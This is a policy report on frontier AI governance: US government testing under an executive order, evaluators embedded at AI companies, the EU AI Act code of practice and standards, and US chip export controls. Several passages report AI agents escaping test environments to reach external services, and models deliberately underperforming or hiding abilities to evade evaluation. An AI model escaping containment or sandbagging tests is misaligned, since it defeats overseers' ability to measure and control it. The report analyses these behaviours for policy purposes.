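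As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and Defense Department contracts. They would assess models against the standard, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently check why one company gets a powerful model early and another doesn't.

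The centres take no money from AI developers, which is an advantage over private auditors. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. A centre that said the threshold was wrong would be criticising its own customer, probably in a classified report. The centres should therefore be better at catching technical errors than political ones. The remedy is cheap and would need no statute, so it looks like one of the easier improvements to campaign for.

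Publishing the criteria for partners also matters because secret criteria could allow political favoritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. The Center, a progressive think tank and critic of President Trump, offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but nothing public would prevent it.

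There is good reason to classify the test questions. A published benchmark of hacking tasks would show attackers what the best models can do, and developers could train their models on it until the scores meant little. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know which companies take part, which kinds of danger officials look for, or whether a given model passed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

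In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave private evaluators an ongoing role inside the company. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced its own a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | NSA and other agencies | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
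| Access | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Who controls what comes out | The government, which shares assessments "as appropriate" | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The evaluators publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The private arrangements are much more open than the government's. They also cover things that testing before release can't, such as how a company uses its models internally. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only afterwards and on OpenAI's terms. An evaluator already working inside the company might notice a problem while it is happening.

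Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Anthropic could presumably end its agreement with METR, while a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic's other evaluators already have less access and more limited rights to publish. The terms on delaying publication also matter, because a warning that arrives six weeks after a release has lost most of its value. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is mild only if evaluators feel free to refuse.

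METR now works inside both companies, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both. Government testers would be a useful second check, especially on weapons, where they know things that private groups can't, but neither they nor private evaluators can stop a release.

### When the government is also a customer

The Center for American Progress argues that the testing scheme is voluntary "in name only", because companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June. There is some direct evidence of pressure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. Hale reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) that the White House was pressing Meta to join the reviews. By August, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were participating, according to the AI Now Institute.

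The government can also use its purchasing to put pressure on AI companies. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers. The NSA still continued testing Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), which makes it harder to believe that officials thought the company's products were unsafe.

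The courts have disagreed about the label, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

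The dispute was about the limits Anthropic insisted on for military use of its models, not about testing, but any company that thinks of refusing a test now knows that a quarrel with the government can lose it contracts. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline, and fear of losing contracts reduces that risk. But officials can use the same pressure for any purpose, including against limits like Anthropic's, which were themselves a kind of safeguard.

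The government is also a customer, which gives it interests that a neutral tester wouldn't have. In the spring, Anthropic shared a preview of Mythos with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. It planned to add another 70, but the White House opposed this, partly on security grounds and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them and the government as well. Officials who help choose the trusted partners are therefore competing with them for access to the model. Giving more hospitals and software companies early access might well have made the public safer.

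The government can apply pressure more openly through contracts. In June Trump also signed a memorandum on AI for national security that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, requires suppliers, as a term of their contracts, to show that their systems are reliable, steerable and controllable. Unlike a phone call from a cabinet secretary, a contract states its terms in advance, and a company can go to court over them. The terms bind only companies that want the government's business, which leaves out most developers of foreign and freely downloadable models. A safeguard that a large American developer builds for the Pentagon may also improve its public version, since the two versions usually share an underlying model.

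### What a hacking test misses

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, it would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI has tested for chemical and biological dangers under its own agreements and may still do so, but the order gives it no new support for that work.

Loss of control is a partial exception. OpenAI's agents had to hack their way out of their test environment in July, so a hacking benchmark identifies the models most able to get out. It doesn't measure whether a model is likely to try. The test also comes late, because a developer's staff may have been using a model for months before the developer offers it to the government.

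A more capable model could hide its abilities during testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being noticed. OpenAI generally found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a dangerous later model hid its abilities without being told to, it would score low on the benchmark, and officials would have no reason to look further.

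Some invented numbers illustrate how much the narrow scope limits the scheme. Suppose that cyberattacks make up 30% of catastrophic risk and that participating developers' models account for 80% of this. If testers find half of the dangerous weaknesses and developers fix 80% of those, the scheme removes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 10% of the total risk. If biological weapons make up another 30% of the risk, covering them as well would double that reduction, whereas making participation compulsory would raise it only to 12%. If testers find just a tenth of the weaknesses, the original scheme removes about 2%. Under the present secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the reduction is closer to 2% or 10%.

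That suggests campaigners should work on the coverage and quality of the tests before spending years on a law to make them compulsory. The executive branch can widen the benchmark on its own, and it produced the whole framework in 60 days. The argument is weaker if a major developer pulls out, because a developer that refuses testing may well have something to hide.

Acting by executive order is fast, but a later president could cancel the order as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's. CAISI, which does the testing, has proved more durable than the orders. It kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI through a change of president and of its own name, and by 2026 it was signing new ones. But it had to stop publishing its results once the White House objected, and only Congress could protect its ability to publish.

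## Standards: the European Union's code of practice and its delayed technical standards

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Most industries settle such questions with standards, which are written descriptions of how to do or measure something. Following a standard is usually voluntary at first, but becomes nearly compulsory once a law or a big customer's contracts refer to it.

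The EU AI Act relies on two sets of standards. The first is a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which experts wrote in about nine months. The second covers technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a power grid. These standards ran so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support. The high-risk rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they show how the EU ordinarily develops technical standards, and a standard for frontier models may one day have to go through the same process.

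### How a standard gains legal force

The AI Act sets broad requirements for companies, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The details come from standards, in four steps.

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. It made its request for AI in May 2023.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes a draft. The national bodies comment on it in a public enquiry and then normally hold a formal vote.
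3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Companies that follow the cited standard gain a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* applies this to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Authorities must treat the company as meeting whichever of those requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

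A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but that costs more and is legally riskier, so most companies follow the standard. The people who write it therefore have considerable power over what the law means in practice.

The code of practice has a slightly weaker effect than a harmonised standard, which is one written at the Commission's request. Article 55 of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists for frontier models, but only the standard would create a presumption that they comply. The code is therefore temporary, though it may be in use for a long time.

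### What general-purpose developers have to do

Since August 2, 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. For models already on sale by August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

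The code's safety and security chapter turns these further duties into ten commitments. In outline, a signatory promises to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess each model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation;
- define measurable risk tiers in advance, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable;
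- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found;
- send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model around the time of release;
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure and within five if they are serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's weights.

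This goes considerably further than California's SB 53, especially on stolen weights and on releasing dangerous models. But both are weakened by letting the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Early drafts of the code included performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them in March and stated that they should not be expected to return.

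*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

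### The AI Office since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission still calls its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission also said it would not necessarily treat signatories of the code as having broken their commitments if they had not carried out all of them immediately.

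On August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office gained the power to demand information, examine a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines can be much larger than those under SB 53. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

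So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Office asked how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

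In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests for information about the summer's escapes from test environments. It later asked for more, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Formal investigations could open in December or January, but on December 4 a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

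The EU's reporting duty has worked better than California's, though not reliably. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, whereas California officials said the same attack fell below their threshold. But two months before that larger attack, there was an early warning that OpenAI did not formally report. In May, its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI may have broken the rule or read it narrowly.

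A bigger legal question is whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that it is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The summer's incidents happened during tests inside the companies, and some of the models had not been released. The Commission says developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The research exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission's case, although legislators wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind. If a court sided with the companies, the Act would not apply at the stage when a loss of control has actually begun, and only new legislation could change that.

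A shortage of staff may limit the Office as much as the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three nonprofits and several researchers argue that the EU should be able to check developers' claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

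### Why the technical standards ran late

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality and followed the standards work closely, wrote that the delay surprised few people involved. JTC 21 had to cover everything from data quality to cybersecurity, for products as different as medical devices and exam software. Smith also cited a shortage of resources, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Its members argued about working methods and who could take part.

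In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by skipping the formal vote on any draft that got a positive result in the public enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. The committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version, so companies may follow a first version with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

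The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It sets out how a company should run its quality management, the internal procedures that keep its products in line with the law (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

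By then the EU had already moved the deadline. Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, gives the late standards as a reason, along with member states' delays in setting up their own authorities. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

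| Months since work began | Code of practice (from September 2024) | High-risk standards (from May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline for the text | 7 | 23 |
| First finished text | 9 | 38 |
| Commission's approval | 10 | 41 |
| Duties apply | 10 | 54, or 62 for AI in regulated products |
| Commission can fine companies | 22 | Does not apply: national authorities mostly enforce these duties |

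### Why the code was faster

The main difference was who had the final say over the text. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the code. The chairs took comments from roughly a thousand participants but did not need their consent, so objectors could not hold up the work. JTC 21 needed broad agreement among people whose employers wanted different things. The code also applied to far fewer companies, and many of the largest had already published safety policies that the chairs could build on.

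Deadlines probably mattered more than the threat of stricter rules. That threat does not explain the gap, because the Act lets the Commission write its own rules if either a code or a standard fails to appear. Developers of general-purpose models faced legal duties from August 2025 whether or not the code was finished, so they had reason to want it. Delay in the high-risk standards led to a postponement, which suited any company that preferred to comply later. Members of future committees may have learned from the Omnibus that missing a deadline has few consequences.

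The code was written quickly partly because it left hard questions open. Agreeing on how many correct answers about virology make a model dangerous would have taken much longer than agreeing that each company should set its own measurable tier. The comparison therefore suggests that appointed experts would finish a detailed frontier standard sooner than a committee working by consensus, but it doesn't show that they could do so in nine months.

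### The American alternative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about 18 months after first asking for comments. The framework divides an organisation's work into four functions: "govern" (assigning responsibility), "map" (identifying a system's uses and risks), "measure" (testing for those risks) and "manage" (acting on the results). A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists help with chemical and biological weapons as a risk.

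NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and nobody checks whether a company that says it follows the framework does. The framework gains force only when other rules refer to it. For example, under a 2025 Texas law, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can use its substantial compliance with NIST's guidance as part of a defence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, so if NIST published a stricter document, state officials could immediately compare those frameworks with it.

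Voluntary standards were among the measures RAND's experts favoured most. Standards like NIST's are easy to adopt because no legislature has to vote on them and no company has to change anything. They are also easy to rewrite. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. These topics have little to do with catastrophic risk, but a later administration could have the passages on weapons removed in the same way.

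### Is influencing standards worth the effort?

The first argument for working on the standards is that a single specialist could influence them with few resources. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts, but they are spread over many documents, and a handful of people may write any given clause. A biosecurity specialist who attended regularly could have more effect on the text than on a bill that every large technology company is lobbying over. The main requirement is time, since someone who joined when the Commission made its request would have waited more than three years for the first standard.

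Standards also spread across borders without a treaty. Soon after the code appeared, CSET suggested that its safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published to comply with California's SB 53, provides some evidence of this. It covers exactly the four risks in the European code, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A company that has built a testing process to meet the European code has little reason to build a weaker one for California. This doesn't help with developers who reject the code, and they may need it most.

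Unlike most charities, companies can afford to send staff to standards meetings for years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Complaints about the committee's openness and mix of experts reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because they have run most of the tests on the strongest models and know best how those tests fail. But the standards also affect the companies that help write them, and an engineer may sincerely believe that a test her employer already passes is good enough.

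The same problem affects enforcement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms developers partly define, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would be inexpensive and would let the Office compare companies, though a company could openly choose a weak test and still comply.

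A more serious objection is that the science is immature. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the signatories recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". A committee that standardised the best biological tests of 2023 would have locked in multiple-choice questions that today's models answer easily. A weak standard can be worse than none, because if passing it carries a presumption of conformity, the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous despite its pass. The risk is greatest for exact test questions and smallest for rules about who runs the test and what happens if the model fails, so a committee could reasonably settle those rules first.

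Standards look like a good target for people with technical knowledge, but not for a general campaign. The best target is probably the harmonised standard that would eventually replace the code's safety chapter, because it would carry a presumption of conformity and could last for a decade. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, work on it should start well before it seems urgent.

### What a useful standard would specify

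To reduce catastrophic risk, a standard has to say which version of the model the developer tests, what result counts as dangerous, what the developer must then do, and who checks. The code leaves most of this to the company. A stricter clause on biological weapons might read as follows (the wording and numbers are invented):

> Before release, the developer shall give at least 110 people without laboratory training a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and give 110 similar people only the internet. Both groups shall attempt the same harmless substitute for a step in making a pathogen. If the results do not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the success rate by ten percentage points or more, the developer shall not release it until an evaluator chosen by the AI Office confirms that its safeguards work. This clause expires after 18 months.

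The words "unless the results rule out" matter most because they put the burden of proof on the developer. If the clause instead blocked a model only when the trial showed a statistically significant increase, a company could test just 20 people in each group. A trial that small would miss a model that raised the success rate from 10% to 30% more than half the time. Under the clause's stricter wording, small trials hurt the developer because they can rule out very little. With 110 people in each group and a 10% success rate using the internet alone, a model that made no difference would pass about four times in five.

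The clause has weaknesses. A harmless substitute may be easier or harder than the real step, and the trial does not measure how much the model would help a trained biologist. A model that recognised the test might also deliberately underperform. The expiry date forces the committee to revisit such problems but creates a gap if the committee is late again, so perhaps the old clause should stay in force until a new one is ready. The figure of ten percentage points is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, which no experiment can justify and which each developer currently makes for itself.

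## US export controls on AI chips

The United States has more influence over the hardware Chinese AI developers use than over the developers themselves. No leading Chinese developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and no American testing law could make one hand over a model. Since October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The evidence on whether this slows Chinese developers is fairly good, but the evidence on whether slowing them makes a catastrophe less likely is much weaker.

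### Why chips can be controlled

Most AI chips pass through the same few companies. Nvidia designs them and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC usually joins the memory and processor in one package, and a server company builds the packages into machines for data centres.

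The narrowest point in the supply chain is lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres), and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Chinese factories have many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC gets finer circuits out of them by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and increases the risk of ruining the chip.

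US export controls can apply to foreign companies such as TSMC and ASML. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American software or equipment can need an American licence, and every leading chip factory uses both. The United States has still preferred to persuade its allies where it could, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own equipment controls in 2023.

Chips are also easier to control than models, whose weights a thief can copy without limit. A smuggler would have to obtain each of the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run needs.

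### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule blocked chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia lowered the data exchange rate and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates too slowly to be good for training models but has fast memory that makes it good for running them.

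| Date | Change | Best Nvidia AI chip that Chinese companies could buy | Its approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed and data exchange | A800, later H800 | 15,800 (H800) |
| October 2023 | Limits based on TPP | H20 | 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Only weaker chips | Lower |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20 | 2,400 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 | 15,800 |

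The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended its controls up the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and added high-bandwidth memory. By then, chips that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer had turned up in a Huawei processor. A month after the 2024 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

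In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, largely exempted 18 allies and partners, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Trusted companies based in those countries could build data centres elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that they could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and less than 7% in any one non-partner country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

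The quotas addressed a real weakness, since a data centre in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shanghai. They also offended friendly governments outside the 18, such as India and Switzerland. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The administration also reversed itself on the H20. In April 2025 it required a licence, which stopped sales, but in July it agreed to grant licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS said the change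 was needed to maintain American technological superiority, which was also the reason for banning such chips.

An H200 calculates about as fast as the H800 that BIS banned in 2023 and has far more memory. Allowing its export is a smaller concession than that comparison suggests, because American developers have moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast. But the executive branch's chip controls have done poorly on durability, since no Chinese developer, American chipmaker or foreign government could have predicted the policy a year ahead.

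### Renting instead of buying

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that China was dodging the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill he introduced with John Moolenaar would have allowed but not required cloud companies to report suspected misuse.

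BIS went much further on November 19, 2026, with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
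- "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system.
- Data centres that already served such customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt.
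- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell B200s. Training with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the chips' top speed, a cluster of that size would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law starts to apply. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier training cluster in one place. It is less effective against companies that only want to run models. They could apparently rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected data centres, since each one can run the model for different customers.

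Much of the rule's effect depends on what exporters "know". A Chinese parent company can conceal its role by using a local firm, and chip sellers have little reason to investigate thoroughly. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them in court. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still change it.

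The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS did not write it alone and may not have written it at all. When the rule was issued, BIS was already under pressure over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips. House Democrats were requesting records to find out whether officials had mishandled the investigation into the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

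### How Congress moved

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt by Congress to restrict chip sales, would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Negotiators removed it from the final text after Nvidia led a lobbying effort backed by the White House, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

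Three new bills were already moving in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that the Senate planned to add them to the next defence bill in response to the administration's looser policy. The Megaspeed case then made them much harder to oppose. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia's technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials allege that she is a Chinese spy. Nvidia later rehired Huang, and in early December senators questioned him about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*,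 called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal.

Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) gives the terms of the three bills as they appear in the final defence bill.

| Act | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Deny every licence to sell chips above a set performance to companies from China and other countries of concern. BIS could not change that level for 18 months, so sales of Blackwell-class chips would stop for at least that long |
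| Chip Security Act | Require a security mechanism on exported data centre chips, so that officials can check whether someone has diverted them |
| Match Act | Control older ASML lithography machines and advanced equipment for joining chips together. If allies do not adopt similar rules, US controls would extend to their equipment |

The package also sets conditions on weaker chips such as the H200. A company could ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it supplies to American customers, and the Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed approval at least 15 days in advance. Chinese companies would need permission to use large amounts of advanced computing power abroad, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

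The new countrywide equipment controls exempt foreign companies' existing factories in China, an exemption that mainly helps Samsung and SK Hynix. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. The Dutch government still found them too strong, as it objects to American rules that apply outside the United States.

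### Why the defence bill matters

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the Pentagon, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A measure attached to it needs no separate debate or vote. Members who dislike chip controls would have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop them, and a president would have to veto it. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* released on December 8 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also includes an act on water resources and another on forests.

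A measure attached to the defence bill becomes law only if it survives the negotiations and the bill is enacted. If the chance of surviving is 30% and the chance of enactment is 95%, the measure has a 28% chance, compared with about 2% for an ordinary bill on its own. Almost all the uncertainty is in the negotiations, which are mostly private. The chair of any committee responsible for the subject can usually keep a measure out. In 2026 the last approval needed came from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, on December 3.

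This arrangement suits a well-connected company as much as a campaigner, since either has to convince only a few people. Nvidia succeeded in 2025 and failed in 2026. But supporters can try again every year with a bill that is likely to pass, and a scandal in the right month can be enough. The approach works best for measures that members can present as defence policy, which is easier with chip controls than with safety audits. Republican leaders also considered using the 2025 defence bill to block state AI laws, but gave up.

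Even a "must-pass" bill can stall. In July the House passed its version by only 216 to 212, because most Democrats objected to the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voter identification law.

By December 9 the final text had reached the House Rules Committee, the last step before a House vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House could vote that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. The chip measures have perhaps an 85% chance of becoming law before this Congress ends in January, a much better chance than any frontier safety bill has had.

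### Do the controls slow China's AI?

Most public estimates of the controls' effect date from 2024 and 2025, before the United States reopened H200 sales. They all indicate that Chinese developers are short of computing power, but they differ on the size of the shortage.

The research group Epoch AI catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers from public reports. In March 2025, systems in the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the catalogue, and those in China had 15%. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to keep large clusters secret, so China's true share may be higher. It also counted chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

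The controls cannot explain the whole difference, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. But Chinese companies clearly want more chips than they can legally get. If they could buy enough Nvidia chips at the normal price, they would have much less reason to rent them in Malaysia or pay smugglers.

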